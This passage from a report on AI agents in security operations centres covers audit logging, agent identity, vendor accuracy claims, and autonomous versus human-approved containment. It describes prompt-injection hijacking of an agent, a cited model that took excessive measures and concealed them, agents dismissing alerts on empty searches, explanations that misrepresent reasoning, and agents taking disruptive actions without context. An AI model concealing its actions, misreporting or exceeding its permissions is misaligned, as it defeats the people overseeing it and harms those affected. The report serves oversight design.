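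Software engineers use a different format, OpenTelemetry, to follow a request through a program and find out why it is slow or failing. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* define fields for the agent's identifier, name and version, the conversation and the model. Separate fields record the model requested and the model that responded, which helps when a provider silently substitutes a newer release. Recording the text of messages is optional and off by default. A SOC that keeps the default will know that an agent made a model call but may not know what evidence the model received.

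These conventions are also unfinished. OpenTelemetry's *Moved* directs readers to a separate repository for them, and Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, writes that the repository had no official release as of 21 August 2026. AWS reports that the maintainers of OCSF and OpenTelemetry have begun working to connect the two. Until they finish, a SOC should keep each product's original record alongside the translated one, because field names may change and a faulty translation can lose the session identifier without anyone noticing.

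### Identifiers for other organisations' agents

A company can give its own agents names and tokens, but it has no such control over outside agents. Mittelsteadt and colleagues, most of them at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, propose that operators of critical infrastructure, starting with finance and healthcare, require an identifier from every outside agent that uses their systems.

In the scheme, each running agent carries a lasting identifier, ideally one that the recipient can verify cryptographically. An attached description gives the agent's model, its permitted actions, the people and organisations responsible for it, and the delegation chain, which links a user to an agent and to any further agents it starts. A registry issues and validates the identifiers and can revoke them.

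The report illustrates this with an invented hospital whose agent submits claims to an insurer. The agent presents a signed token stating that it may submit claims and naming the employee who authorised it. The insurer's server checks the signature against the registry and lets the agent in. Partway through a claim, the agent requests the patient's past insurance records. This is outside its permissions, so the insurer's security team blocks it, sends the agent's identifier to the health sector's warning network and contacts the hospital. The hospital's staff discover that a malicious prompt had hijacked the agent.

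The insurer caught this agent because the hijacker made it ask for something unusual. A more careful attacker would make it submit false claims, which its permissions allow. Mittelsteadt and colleagues acknowledge that an identifier alone cannot show whether an agent is compromised, and they present it as one source of evidence to combine with others. The identifier's most reliable benefit is probably a faster response, because the insurer knows at once whom to call and other companies can search their logs for the same identifier.

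The report also treats a missing or invalid identifier as a warning sign that calls for closer logging and stricter traffic limits. It argues that the scheme is useful even if only a plurality of agents take part. That may be enough for tracking the agents that carry identifiers, but a missing identifier is informative only when most legitimate agents have one. If half of the harmless agents arrive without identifiers, a missing identifier does little to help find the harmful ones.

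Some agents will stay outside the scheme. Attackers who run a model on their own machines will usually send no identifier. An agent that operates an ordinary web browser can look just like a person and has no simple way to present an identifier. Attackers may also steal identifiers or change them often so that nobody can connect their actions. Current technology is better at verifying who operates an agent than what the agent is allowed to do or which code it runs.

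The scheme is still a proposal, and there are already several competing, incompatible formats for agent identity. The ITU began work on a common data model only in June 2026. The problem is easier inside one company, where a single identity system can issue, check and cancel the identifiers of all its agents. A SOC can therefore start with its own agents and those of other teams in the company, without waiting for a common standard.

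### Weak records and how to strengthen them

Many companies run automated tasks under a service account, a login that belongs to a program. If five agents share one, the log shows the same name for all of them. Attribit ID's *Security leaders*, a page on a framework for agent identity, lists this as a threat and describes using a short-lived token for each call to address it. The token records that the agent is acting on behalf of a particular user. Old systems that accept only a username and password can't read such tokens. For those systems, the company can at least give each agent its own account, or send the agents' requests through a gateway that records which agent made each one.

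An agent that writes its own log might leave things out. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite Anthropic's tests of early versions of its Claude Mythos Preview model, which sometimes took excessive measures to finish difficult tasks and occasionally concealed them. An intruder who controls an agent has an even stronger motive to hide what it does. As a first defence, the systems that the agent uses should also keep records. If the agent's log lists 212 downloads and the file store's log lists 240, the SOC can detect the discrepancy without trusting the agent's account. The agent should also have no permission to change or delete records after it has sent them.

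Cryptography can expose later changes to records. The log platform computes a digital fingerprint of each record and includes it in the next one, so altering an old record breaks the chain from that point on. Someone who controls the whole platform could recompute the chain, so the latest fingerprint should also go to a separate system. The chain does not show whether a record was accurate when it was written. IETF's *Verifiable ACRs* (2026), a working draft submitted to the body that sets internet standards, addresses the harder question of whether an agent's recorded output faithfully represents what it did. The draft was due to expire in August 2026.

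The cost of storage depends mostly on whether the company records only the SOC's agents or other employees' agents too. CORTEX, the team of agents that Wei and colleagues tested, used 23,600 tokens per alert, which is about 95 kilobytes of text at roughly four characters per token. A SOC with a hundred alerts a day would therefore add less than ten megabytes a day. If 5,000 employees each gave an agent 20 tasks of that size a day, the company would add more than nine gigabytes a day.

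Most of that volume is text that nobody will read again. A SOC can keep the short fields, such as the agent, the target and the session, for a year and the full text for a month. If it discovers an attack in the third month, it will have only the short fields to show what the agent read. AWS recommends columnar storage, which keeps all the values of one field together so that a search for a session does not have to read the other fields. AWS says this reduces the cost of storage and searches but gives no figures.

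The full text is also the most sensitive part. An employee may ask a work assistant how to word a complaint about her manager or what her medical leave covers, and a complete log would show this to every analyst with access. Mittelsteadt and colleagues see a conflict between keeping detailed records for investigations and the principle of data minimisation in European data-protection law, under which organisations should keep only the personal data they need. They suggest retention periods tied to a stated purpose, and techniques for comparing incidents across organisations without revealing which ones are involved. These techniques add complexity, and few organisations use them. Within one company, simpler measures help a great deal. The platform can replace names with codes until an analyst opens a case, and require a recorded reason before anyone reads a conversation.

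The last weakness is in the explanations agents give. Microsoft's field for the "thought process" could lead analysts to treat its contents as an account of why the agent acted. Mittelsteadt and colleagues warn that such explanations may not represent the system's real reasoning. They also cite research in which poorly designed explanations gave analysts misplaced confidence or made their decisions worse.

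Reviewers can catch unsupported statements in an agent's report by checking each one against the agent's tool calls. If the agent in the clerk's case had written "no other accounts affected" after searching for a single network address, the text of the search would have shown that the claim was too broad. An agent's report should therefore link each factual statement to the search and records that support it, and reviewers should give little weight to statements without such a link.

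### One central store or searches across many

A company can copy all these records into its log platform, or leave them where they were created and run each search across several places, which is called federated search. In *Paving the Way for Unified Cybersecurity*, Agbabian describes how Splunk introduced federated search for security data that customers keep in Amazon's storage.

A central store suits detection rules, which run every few minutes and often need records from several products at once. For example, a rule that flags large night-time downloads unless they belong to an agent's session must combine the file store's records with the agent's. Copies in a central store also survive if an intruder deletes the originals. But the company pays to move and keep data that it may never search, and an intruder who gets into the store could read about everyone's work in one place.

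Federated search avoids most of the copying and leaves sensitive text under the control of the department that produced it. But each search is only as fast as its slowest source, and its results may be incomplete. One product may keep records for a year and another for two weeks, and a third may be offline when the search runs. Incomplete results are especially dangerous with agents, because those that Tsegai and colleagues studied readily dismissed alerts after empty searches. A federated search has to report "source unavailable" separately from "no records found", or an agent may take a broken connection as evidence that nothing happened.

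For most SOCs, it makes sense to put the short fields in the central platform, where rules can use them, and keep the full conversations and search results in cheaper storage, each under an identifier that the central record repeats. Microsoft lets customers do something close to this by sending Sentinel's agent events only to its data lake. The SOC then has to coordinate the deletion dates in both stores. If the research agent's own store erases conversations after 30 days, an analyst who looks up session 7f3a in the second month will still find a record of Kaya's request, but not its text.

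## Two opposed views: let agents act at once, or ask a person first

Complete records let a SOC reconstruct what an agent did and which evidence it had, but the SOC still has to decide in advance whether the agent may act on its own verdict. In the clerk's case, the alert reached the agent at 3:23 a.m., and at 3:41 an analyst accepted its proposal to disable her account. Supporters of autonomous response want the agent to disable the account as soon as the evidence is clear, with a review afterwards. Supporters of human approval accept the delay because they think a person should agree to any action that could disrupt the organisation's work.

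Most people who argue about this in public have a commercial interest in the answer. A security company whose agents act alone can take on customers without hiring analysts, while a company that sells its analysts' time benefits when customers believe they need people.

### The case for acting at once

The argument starts with the alerts that nobody investigates. *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC* (Kelly, 2026) reports a survey by the agent vendor Dropzone AI in which organisations never investigated 55 per cent of their alerts, and only 2 per cent of organisations fully investigated every one. Intezer, another vendor, says a typical large customer gets 450,000 alerts a year, or about 1,230 a day. Prophet's survey found a median investigation time of 45 minutes per alert. At that rate, investigating them all would take more than a hundred full shifts a day.

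Some of the unread alerts are real. According to a May article in The Hacker News (2026), based on Intezer's data, Intezer's product examined the memory of the computers behind 82,000 alerts and found 2,600 active infections. In 51 per cent of these, the security software had already marked the threat as dealt with. An analyst short of time would have believed the label and moved on. This is the best evidence for investigating every alert, because finding malicious code in a computer's memory depends little on anyone's judgement.

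Supporters also argue that waiting helps the intruder. Blackpoint Cyber runs a SOC for managed service providers, the companies that look after computers for smaller businesses. In July 2026 it released an agent that contains attacks on Microsoft and Google work accounts. According to Blackpoint Cyber's *The Clock Is Ticking*, a filter first separates likely threats from noise. If the agent is confident enough to pass a set threshold, it suspends the account, forces a password reset, ends active sessions and logs its reasoning. If not, it sends the case and its reasoning to an analyst. Containment takes less than two minutes on average and 21 seconds at best.

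The agent acts on suspicious sign-ins and inbox rules, among other patterns, so it is meant for cases like the clerk's. At Blackpoint's average speed, it would have locked the intruder out of her account by about 3:25, some 16 minutes before the analyst's approval. In a SOC with nobody on the night shift, the difference would be several hours. The chief executive of the security company Mitiga goes further in TechRadar's *Security at machine speed*, arguing that slow approvals of every kind, including those for buying new tools, have become a risk in themselves.

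Blackpoint had its agent recommend actions before letting it take them. In *Blackpoint Cyber CEO Says New AI SOC Agent Marks Next Evolution* (Fairfield, 2026), chief executive Gagan Singh says this stage lasted a long time, with analysts asking whether they would have done the same. He adds that the agent follows the company's procedures every time and does not tire at the end of a shift. Checking recommendations against analysts' judgement is a sensible way to test an agent, but Blackpoint has published only the speeds, not how often the agent wrongly suspends an account. Singh says time to containment was the only measure that ultimately mattered to him, but an agent could do very well on that measure by suspending every account with an odd sign-in.

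Blackpoint's descriptions of the agent's training also differ. Its blog post mentions millions of protected accounts and thousands of breaches, while its press release from the same day (Blackpoint Cyber, 2026) mentions nearly a million accounts and hundreds of breaches.

Mistakes matter less if somebody can undo them, and many containment steps are easy to undo. Help Net Security's *Pondurance MDR Essentials uses autonomous SOC to tackle AI-driven attacks* (2026) describes a product that can act when it detects an account takeover with high confidence. It can end the user's sessions, cancel the tokens that keep apps signed in, make the user set up two-factor authentication again, and suspend the account until an analyst has reviewed it. If the agent ends a legitimate session by mistake, the employee only has to sign in again. Google Cloud also advertises "autonomous investigation, containment,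 and response".

Aqsa Taylor, chief security evangelist at the vendor Exaforce, says that customers have accepted the argument faster than she expected. *I underestimated how fast security teams would trust AI to act*, her sponsored article in Help Net Security from October 2026, describes teams that begin with an AI that only recommends. They log every step, and once the AI has a good record on the most time-consuming kinds of alert, they let it act within limits they define. Her example is Invisible Technologies, whose small security team cut its average investigation time by 95 per cent and regained working time equivalent to more than six full-time employees.

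Taylor recounts one investigation in detail. Exaforce's product traced suspicious activity on a cloud account to a workspace that employees share, and the team confirmed that it was harmless. The case shows that a customer trusted an AI's findings after checking them, but not that it let the AI contain an attack alone. Taylor herself wants people to keep making the decisions with the gravest consequences.

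### Where the 98 per cent figure comes from

In July 2026, another article in The Hacker News argued for autonomy, claiming that 98 per cent of more than 25 million company alerts "can be resolved autonomously". It drew on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, automatic thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. It proposed that a fast layer of software examine every alert and reach verdicts without asking permission, while people deliberate over the remaining 2 per cent.

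The alerts came from Intezer's customers, and Intezer's own product judged them. The May article reports that the product escalated fewer than 2 per cent of alerts to a person and, separately, that 98 per cent of its verdicts were accurate. The July claim rests on the escalation rate. If the product passed 2 per cent of alerts to people, it handled the other 98 per cent alone, but it may have handled some of them wrongly. The escalation rate doesn't measure accuracy, since a product could avoid escalating any alerts by closing them all unread.

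The argument therefore depends on the accuracy figure. *Quality Assurance in Intezer's Autonomous SOC* (Tevet, 2025), written by Intezer's chief executive, explains how the company measured accuracy at that time. Intezer's analysts checked a random 5 per cent of alerts, and customers could mark any verdict with a thumbs up or down. Random sampling is a good choice because it includes alerts that the product closed, which customers have little reason to open. But the analysts who checked the sample were judging their own company's product.

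They also have a lot to check. The product processed 5.4 million alerts in 2024, according to Intezer's *The SOC Magnificent Quadrant*, so 5 per cent is 270,000 checks. Even at five minutes each, these would take about a dozen people a full year. Many of the checks are probably much shorter than a real investigation, or come from customers' thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings.

Like Elastic's 92 per cent, Intezer's single figure can hide missed attacks, because nearly all alerts are harmless. Intezer published separate rates for 2024. *3 Critical Metrics for Evaluating AI SOC Solutions* (Tevet, 2025) reports that the product correctly judged 97.7 per cent of harmless alerts and 93.45 per cent of real threats, which means it misjudged roughly one real threat in 15.

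Schonberg (2026), writing for Intezer in *Alert fatigue is costing you*, says that nearly 1 per cent of confirmed incidents began as alerts labelled low severity, which most SOCs skip. For an example organisation with 450,000 alerts a year, Intezer puts the number of such threats at about 50, and The Hacker News at 54. The May article calls this 1 per cent of the 450,000 alerts, but that would be 4,500. The number makes sense only as 1 per cent of confirmed incidents, which would mean the organisation has about 5,400 incidents a year.

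At the 2024 rate, the product would misjudge about 350 of those 5,400. If it now judges 98 per cent of real threats correctly, it would still misjudge 108, twice as many as the 54 it is supposed to find among alerts that would otherwise go unread. One intrusion often raises several alerts, so some of these mistakes would be discovered another way. Human analysts also misjudge alerts, and Intezer's figures do not include a comparison with them. Even so, a customer who hears "98 per cent" probably doesn't expect a hundred or more misjudged threats a year. In Prophet's survey, Kohgadai found that 19 per cent of AI users rely on the vendor's accuracy figures as a way of validating verdicts.

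The figure supports the argument about volume. If an agent escalates 2 per cent of 450,000 alerts, people receive about 25 a day. At 45 minutes each, that is 19 hours of work, which a team of ten can manage. But the figure concerns verdicts, so it does not directly support automatic containment. According to Intezer's *The AI SOC platform*, the product contains threats only within a policy that the customer sets. Its forensic analysis covers only alerts from computers. For a suspicious email sign-in like the clerk's, the product instead uses threat intelligence and classifiers, and searches for context.

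### The case for asking a person first

Dan Petrillo, vice-president of product at BlueVoyant, argues in Rowe's *AI in the SOC* that complete autonomy is the wrong goal. BlueVoyant monitors customers' systems with its own analysts. Petrillo wants AI to triage alerts, gather context, draft reports and recommend responses, while people remain accountable for decisions and keep control of any action that follows.

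His main objection is that agents lack context. Information about one event is spread across several tools, and some of it may be missing. In his example, a firewall supplier's update breaks the parser, the software that translates the firewall's records for the log platform. The records stop making sense, perhaps for months, and somebody has to notice, work out what happened in the meantime and repair the parser. An agent that searches the log platform during that time will find nothing suspicious and may then dismiss a real attack, as agents often did in the experiment by Tsegai and colleagues.

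Other context never appears in a log. Suppose an agent sees a server send an unusual amount of data to a new address at 11 p.m. and isolates the server. The server runs the payroll, it is the last working day of the month, and the company changed banks that week. An analyst who knew this would have called the finance director before isolating it. The agent would leave several thousand people unpaid the next morning, even though there was no attack.

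Petrillo also considers the consequences of missed attacks too serious for security leaders to accept a system that acts without clear oversight. When an incident becomes a business matter, somebody has to explain it to executives, coordinate the people affected and write a report that withstands scrutiny. An organisation cannot hold software accountable for a bad decision, even when the software is to blame.

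Ndichu and colleagues, most of whom work at a Japanese public research institute, have the least commercial interest in this debate. They conclude in their survey that the evidence "does not yet support fully autonomous AI decision-making" in security-critical work. They reviewed 119 publications and found that only a few of the 87 core studies tested a system in a working SOC. Most used public datasets or simulations, which leave out much of what makes live alerts difficult. In one field study they cite, 45 analysts put 3,090 queries to GPT-4 over ten months, mainly to make sense of what they were seeing, and did not hand it high-stakes decisions.

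The survey found a lack of evidence, which gives a SOC good reason to distrust claims of safe autonomy but does not show that human approval leads to better results. The survey also dates from May 2026, before Blackpoint released its agent, and many of the studies tested much older models.

Harvey, which sells AI to lawyers, has built a SOC around human review. In *Building an Agentic Security Operations Center*, Parowski (2026) describes agents that work around the clock but cannot change the live system until a person has reviewed the change. As an AI vendor, Harvey has an interest in showing that agents are useful. It also has an interest in appearing careful, because its customers give it confidential contracts and litigation files.

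Every morning, for instance, an agent compares public warnings about new attacks with Harvey's detection rules. If it finds a gap, agents research the attack, combine their findings, test a new rule on real data and write it up as a pull request, a proposed code change that a person has to accept. Agents propose changes to noisy rules the same way. Harvey has gone from 75 detection rules to more than 400, while its weekly alerts have fallen from about 300,000 to 20,000, or from 4,000 per rule to about 50.

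Parowski finds the agents extraordinary at tedious work such as removing duplicates and writing documentation, but "merely competent" at work that demands judgement. Human review is particularly valuable for changes to rules, where a few minutes of a person's time can protect thousands of later verdicts. If an agent wrongly closes an alert, the SOC may miss one attack, but if it wrongly tunes a rule, the SOC may never see another alert of that kind.

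Harvey's example covers less than the phrase "human review on every production change" might suggest. Its agents sort the alert queue every hour and choose which groups of alerts deserve a deeper investigation, without a person approving each choice. Parowski does not describe any agent that contains attacks. A new detection rule can usually wait until morning for review, but a stolen account needs an immediate response. Parowski acknowledges that review queues and human approval do not slow attackers down.

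### How each side answers the other

Supporters of autonomy answer the complaint that agents lack context by giving them more of it, as Elastic did with investigation guides, personnel data and past cases. Exaforce maps how accounts, machines and cloud services relate to one another, and Intezer's product learns from tickets and analysts' notes. This works for anything somebody has written down, but the change of bank in the payroll case might be in an email the agent has no permission to read, or known only to the finance director.

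The argument for letting agents act at once is harder to dismiss on missed attacks. Its supporters reply that organisations already miss attacks in alerts they never open, so agents should be compared with a tired team that reads half its queue. Human approval, as usually described, does not solve this problem either, because it takes effect only when an agent proposes an action. If the agent wrongly judges an alert benign, it proposes nothing, and nobody can object.

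To catch such errors, people would have to review the alerts that agents close, which at Intezer's typical organisation means more than 1,200 reviews a day. Approving containment would mean about 15 decisions a day, if each of its 5,400 yearly incidents called for one. Any SOC can manage that many if someone is available to make them. Alert volume is therefore a strong reason to let agents close alerts, but a weak reason to let them contain attacks. The case for automatic containment depends almost entirely on how much harm an intruder can do before a person approves containment.

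Supporters of approval answer that undoing an action does not undo its effects. An administrator can restore a doctor's disabled account in a minute, but the doctor may have needed a patient's records during the hour before anyone noticed. An agent can also repeat a mistake very quickly. In *The SOC Is No Longer Human-First, And That Changes Everything*, Ledesma (2026) argues that no human team can match the volume of modern attacks without AI. But he also warns that if attackers compromised the system that coordinates a SOC's agents, it could issue harmful commands far faster than a human intruder could. Ledesma directs security operations at the vendor N-able, which gives him no obvious reason to exaggerate the dangers.

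Fast containment may also warn the intruder. In the clerk's case, the agent discovered only in its last search that somebody had opened a colleague's account at 2:50 a.m. If it had suspended the clerk's account at once and stopped there, the intruder would still have been in the colleague's account and would have known that the SOC had noticed. The remedy may simply be for the agent to contain the first account and keep searching.

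The argument about accountability is weaker than it seems. Singh says that Blackpoint's analysts set the limits on what its agent does, and Intezer's customers approve the policy for automatic response. A named person can answer for such a policy, just as an executive answers for the charter that lets an analyst disable accounts at night. The organisation still loses something, because the person who approved the policy did not consider the particular account and could not foresee the reasoning that would lead the agent to act on it, whereas the author of a playbook can largely foresee what would lead it to act.

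In practice, the companies differ less than their slogans suggest. Blackpoint's agent leaves uncertain cases to people, and BlueVoyant has moved towards automation. In June 2026, BlueVoyant's chief executive, Hernandez (2026), announced in *BlueVoyant AI* an agent that carries out containment automatically on known patterns, while a person decides when the stakes are higher. A month later, techpartner.news' *BlueVoyant launches agentic SecOps platform built on Microsoft stack* (2026) quoted him as saying, "We're not augmenting the SOC." Petrillo had defended augmentation. The company still promises to keep people in the decision loop, but reviewing a containment step after the agent has taken it is different from approving it beforehand.

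### Four questions of fact

The disagreement is partly about values. A hospital and an online shop may reasonably differ on how much disruption they will accept to stop data theft. But much of the disagreement depends on facts, and the answers to four questions would change what a careful SOC ought to do.

1. How soon after the first alert does an intruder do serious harm? If it usually takes hours, approval costs little. If it takes minutes, an approved action will often come too late.
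2. How often are agents' verdicts wrong on live alerts, counting false positives and missed attacks separately? Wrong verdicts of malicious make automatic containment costly, and wrong verdicts of benign make automatic closure dangerous.
3. How many of an agent's mistakes does a person catch when asked to approve its work? Analysts who accept nearly everything add delay and very little protection.
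4. How easily can an attacker manipulate an agent, so that it closes a real alert or disables the wrong accounts? An error rate measured on ordinary alerts is a poor guide if intruders can produce errors whenever they want them.

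## The middle view: granting authority action by action

The answers to those four questions differ from one action to the next. Ending the clerk's sessions by mistake does far less harm than wrongly isolating the payroll server. Supporters of graduated authority therefore grant permission for each kind of action, not to the agent as a whole. The agent does some things alone and needs human approval for others, and the SOC lets it do more alone as evidence accumulates.

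Whether an action belongs on the list depends on the agent's record with it, the cost of an error and whether somebody can undo it. An invented policy for the clerk's company might look like this:

| Action | If the agent is wrong | Can somebody undo it? | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| End a user's sessions | The user signs in again | Nothing to undo | Agent alone |
| Disable an ordinary employee's account | The employee cannot work | Yes, in minutes | Agent alone at night, approval by day |
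| Disable an administrator's account | Urgent repairs may stop | Yes, but the delay remains | Human approval |
| Isolate a production server | Customers lose a service | Partly, as lost business may not return | Human approval |
| Wipe a laptop | Files and evidence disappear | No | People only |
| Close an alert as benign | An attack may continue | Only if somebody looks again | Agent alone for listed false positives |

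Closing an alert may not be the safest action in the table, even though an analyst can reopen it with one click, because somebody has to notice the mistake first.

### Published schemes for dividing authority

Several schemes borrow the numbered levels used for self-driving cars. *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) defines five. At Level 0, analysts do everything by hand. At Level 1, the AI ranks alerts and recommends actions. At Level 2, it prepares an action, such as isolating a critical server, and waits for an analyst to confirm. At Level 3, it removes phishing emails, blocks network addresses and isolates infected machines on its own, but involves people when its confidence is low or the attack is new. At Level 4, it handles whole incidents, including ransomware, while people audit its decisions and set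 policy.

They also propose a formula for choosing the level:

```
autonomy = 1 − (a × complexity + b × risk) × (1 − trust)
```

Complexity, risk and trust run from 0 to 1, and a and b are weights. Trust rises with the agent's past performance, how well it explains its decisions and its certainty. Suppose the action is to isolate a company's main database, with a complexity of 0.5, a risk of 0.9 and both weights at 0.5. An agent with a trust score of 0.9 gets an autonomy of 0.93, which is Level 4. At a trust score of 1, the formula gives full autonomy whatever the risk. The formula has no separate term for reversibility, so an agent with a good record on ordinary cases could gain the authority to take an irreversible action.

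In *Symbiotic Human–AI Collaboration For Augmented Cybersecurity Operations*, Yaich, Balondrade and colleagues also use five levels (0 to 4) and add four types of agent. An Assistant only advises. An Auto-Pilot runs scripted steps under stable conditions. A Companion reasons through difficult cases with an analyst. An Operator decides and acts alone within limits, for example to contain an attack in real time. The types overlap, so a Level 3 agent could be either an Auto-Pilot or a Companion, and a SOC cannot tell from the level alone what the agent may do.

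The more useful part of Yaich and colleagues' work is a study of 29 SOC tasks, which they sorted by the thinking, attention and coordination each one requires. Very few were quick, undemanding and suitable for one person, the qualities that best suit a task to automation. Carrying out a technical response was among the easier tasks, but choosing the response required slow, careful thought from several people. Unlike a playbook, an agent is given the authority to make that choice. The team has not yet built or tested its agents.

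*A2C* (2024) divides decisions into three modes. In automation, the AI decides alone. In augmentation, it passes the cases it is unsure of to a person. In collaboration, a person and the AI explore a problem together because neither has a ready answer. Yaich and colleagues report that the framework reduced analysts' self-reported fatigue by 30 per cent in triage exercises, but object that it does not explain when to switch modes. The objection matters most for containment, because an agent that asks for help only when unsure will isolate the main database without asking if it is confident enough.

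A stricter approach makes reversibility a fixed limit. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) proposes a design in which an agent working alone can take only reversible actions, such as ending a session, and needs a person's authorisation to wipe data or destroy a credential. For every action it proposes, the agent must also write a reversal script that the analyst can run with one click. Even a reversible action can do serious damage, so the system first tries each one on a digital copy of the network. This should catch an attempt to quarantine the only working DNS server, without which computers cannot find one another by name. The copy reproduces the network's layout, so it probably would not show that an action would disrupt a business deadline, such as a payroll due that night.

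Finance has a similar problem with agents that make payments. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) ranks agents by their autonomy, the reversibility of their actions and how much a failure could affect. It argues that detecting and reversing mistakes cannot be enough when a harm is irreversible and greater than the firm can accept. In those cases, the agent must lack permission to take the action, or the action must go through a separate process that involves no agent. For a SOC, this means giving the agent credentials that don't allow it to wipe laptops, because it may misread or ignore an instruction not to wipe them.

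### How OpenAI and Elastic widen authority

In August 2026, after AI agents had broken into systems at OpenAI and Hugging Face, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the company's defences in *The Defender's Window*. AI models triage almost all of OpenAI's initial security alerts before a person sees them. The company is connecting more detections to automatic responses within set limits, and people remain responsible for the highest-impact decisions. Brockman does not list the automatic responses or say how often the models' verdicts are wrong.

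He advises other organisations to start with an agent that reviews alerts analysts have already resolved, rather than trying to build an autonomous SOC. The agent can read logs but not change anything. It summarises the evidence and recommends a verdict, and a person makes every decision. As confidence grows, the agent can comment on proposed code changes, then triage live alerts, and finally close narrowly defined false positives by itself.

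Resolved alerts make a good first test because the answers already exist and a mistake harms nobody. But the SOC has to hide the analysts' closing notes, or the agent may copy them. Each type of alert also needs to be defined narrowly. An engineer can check whether "sign-ins by our own vulnerability scanner, from its usual address" is safe, but "sign-ins by travelling employees" is too broad because it would include the intruder in the clerk's account.

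Elastic's agents reach the same verdict as its analysts 92 per cent of the time overall, but the company lets AI close 12 per cent of its cases. It published the AI's accuracy at every confidence level and the query that produced the figures, so that other SOCs can run the query on their own cases. A SOC can then set its confidence threshold for letting AI close cases at the level where disagreements between AI and analysts become rare enough.

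Suppose an agent has judged 1,000 past cases harmless. It stated a confidence of at least 95 per cent in 120 of them, and analysts disagreed with one of those judgements. They disagreed with 90 of the other 880. If the SOC accepts one disagreement in a hundred, it can automate only the first group. Even for that group, the evidence is weak, because 120 cases are too few to rule out a true disagreement rate as high as 4 per cent.

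Once the agent automatically closes the cases it is most confident about, analysts no longer record their own verdicts on them, so the SOC cannot tell whether its accuracy on those cases is falling. Analysts therefore need to keep judging a random sample of these cases, preferably without seeing the agent's answer.

In Elastic's product, automatic closure is off by default. When turned on, it covers only false positives above a confidence threshold that the customer sets. Elastic advises customers to begin by letting the AI add notes and tags.

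The vendor Swimlane sets thresholds by type of case. Its *How AI Can Deliver Clear and Defensible SOC Verdicts* recommends that agents and analysts first judge the same cases independently. If they agree on a type of case at least 98 per cent of the time, that type becomes a candidate for automatic closure. If they agree 90 per cent of the time, an analyst confirms each verdict with one click. Before relying on its agents, Swimlane compared them with about 35,000 human investigations. Independent judgement makes this a better test than Elastic's, but agents can still miss attacks even when the agreement rate is high.

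### When acting at once costs less than waiting

A simple calculation shows why one threshold cannot suit every action. Let p be the probability that an alert is a real attack, C the cost of a wrong containment, and D the extra damage an intruder does while the agent waits for approval. If the agent acts at once, the organisation loses C whenever the alert was harmless, an expected loss of (1 − p) × C. If the agent waits, the organisation loses D whenever the attack was real, an expected loss of p × D. Acting at once is better when the first loss is smaller:

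```
(1 − p) × C < p × D,   which means   p > C / (C + D)
```

If D is $50,000 and C is $2,000, isolating an employee's laptop is justified once the chance of a real attack exceeds about 4 per cent. For a production database with the same D but C at $500,000, the threshold is about 91 per cent. These amounts are illustrative. The table shows how the threshold changes with D.

| Action | Cost if wrong (C) | Threshold, D = $5,000 | Threshold, D = $50,000 | Threshold, D = $500,000 |
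|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate a laptop | $2,000 | 29% | 4% | 0.4% |
| Isolate a production database | $500,000 | 99% | 91% | 50% |

The three values of D might represent an analyst at her desk, an analyst asleep but on call, and nobody available until morning. An agent can therefore reasonably have more authority at night than during the day, even though its verdicts are no better.

The rule assumes that containment works, that the analyst's time costs nothing, and that the analyst always decides correctly. It also assumes that the organisation would have to isolate the database in a real attack anyway, so doing it early adds no cost. The assumption that the analyst always decides correctly is the easiest to relax. If analysts stop only a share q of the wrong containments that agents propose, waiting is worth less, and the threshold falls to qC / (qC + D). With q at one half, the database's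 threshold drops from 91 to 83 per cent. If analysts approve every proposal, q is zero and the threshold falls to zero.

Someone has to estimate C and D. *Design Principles for the Construction of a Benchmark Evaluating Security Operation Capabilities* (2026) would test whether agents can reason about both. To justify a containment step, the agent must weigh data security against keeping systems and the business running, cite log records, and predict what will happen if nobody acts. An agent may predict an intruder's next move quite well, but it is less likely to know how much an hour without the payroll server would harm the business, so the organisation should set C in advance for each class of system.

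Closing an alert needs a separate calculation. Suppose a person's review costs $60 and always catches an attack, and a missed attack costs $500,000. Closing the alert without review saves money only if the chance of an attack is below 60/500,000, or about one in 8,000. In the large SOC that Ndichu and colleagues cite, about one alert in 10,000 was linked to a true attack, so the average alert there would be only just below that threshold. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a class of alerts is below it, analysts would have to check about 25,000 closures and find no missed attack. Few SOCs could do that for each type of alert. This supports Brockman's advice to automate narrow false positives, where an engineer can explain why the alert is harmless and need not rely on counting alone.

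### Where the rule fails

The rule needs a reliable estimate of p, and an agent's stated confidence may be a poor substitute. This hardly matters for the laptop, because a true probability of either 60 or 95 per cent is far above the 4 per cent threshold. For the database, an agent that is right only 80 per cent of the time when it states 95 per cent will act when it should have waited. The calculation is therefore least reliable for the most disruptive actions, which is a good reason to keep people in charge of them. An intruder who can manipulate the agent's evidence can also raise or lower p.

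Each wrong isolation can also cost more as their number grows. If 100 laptops each have a 5 per cent chance of being under attack, then under the rule the agent should isolate them all, because the expected cost of wrong isolations is $190,000, against $250,000 in damage from waiting. But losing 95 healthy laptops in one day may cost a company much more than 95 times the loss of one. The errors may also share a cause. If a faulty update makes the same program look malicious on 3,000 laptops, the agent could isolate all of them while applying the rule correctly each time. A limit on isolations per hour, after which the agent must ask an analyst, would prevent this.

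A hospital cannot sensibly put a price on disconnecting a patient monitor and accept the risk because the expected cost is low. For systems like this, it is better to adopt the fixed limit proposed for irreversible payments in finance and never allow the agent to act, however confident it is.

The rule also compares only two options, and there is often a third. Suppose the agent could suspend the one suspicious account on the database, which would cost $5,000 if wrong and prevent 80 per cent of the $50,000 damage. That is worth doing if the probability of a real attack is above about 11 per cent, compared with 91 per cent for isolating the whole database. The agent could suspend the account at once and ask a person whether to isolate the database. This is probably the best argument for graduated authority, because a small action by the agent can give a person time to consider a larger one.

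### Official guidance and who answers for a mistake

On 1 May 2026, the American cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) released *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services* with the US National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain. The guidance is for organisations that build or use agents of any kind. According to a law firm's summary on Mondaq, the agencies recommend starting with lower-risk tasks and widening an agent's autonomy only as security controls mature. They also recommend meaningful human oversight of high-impact or irreversible actions.

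CyberScoop reports that the agencies want a person to approve high-impact actions, and want the system's designers, not the agent, to decide which actions those are. Otherwise an agent could avoid approval by classifying an action as minor. For a SOC, this means writing the list of permissions before an incident and enforcing it outside the model.

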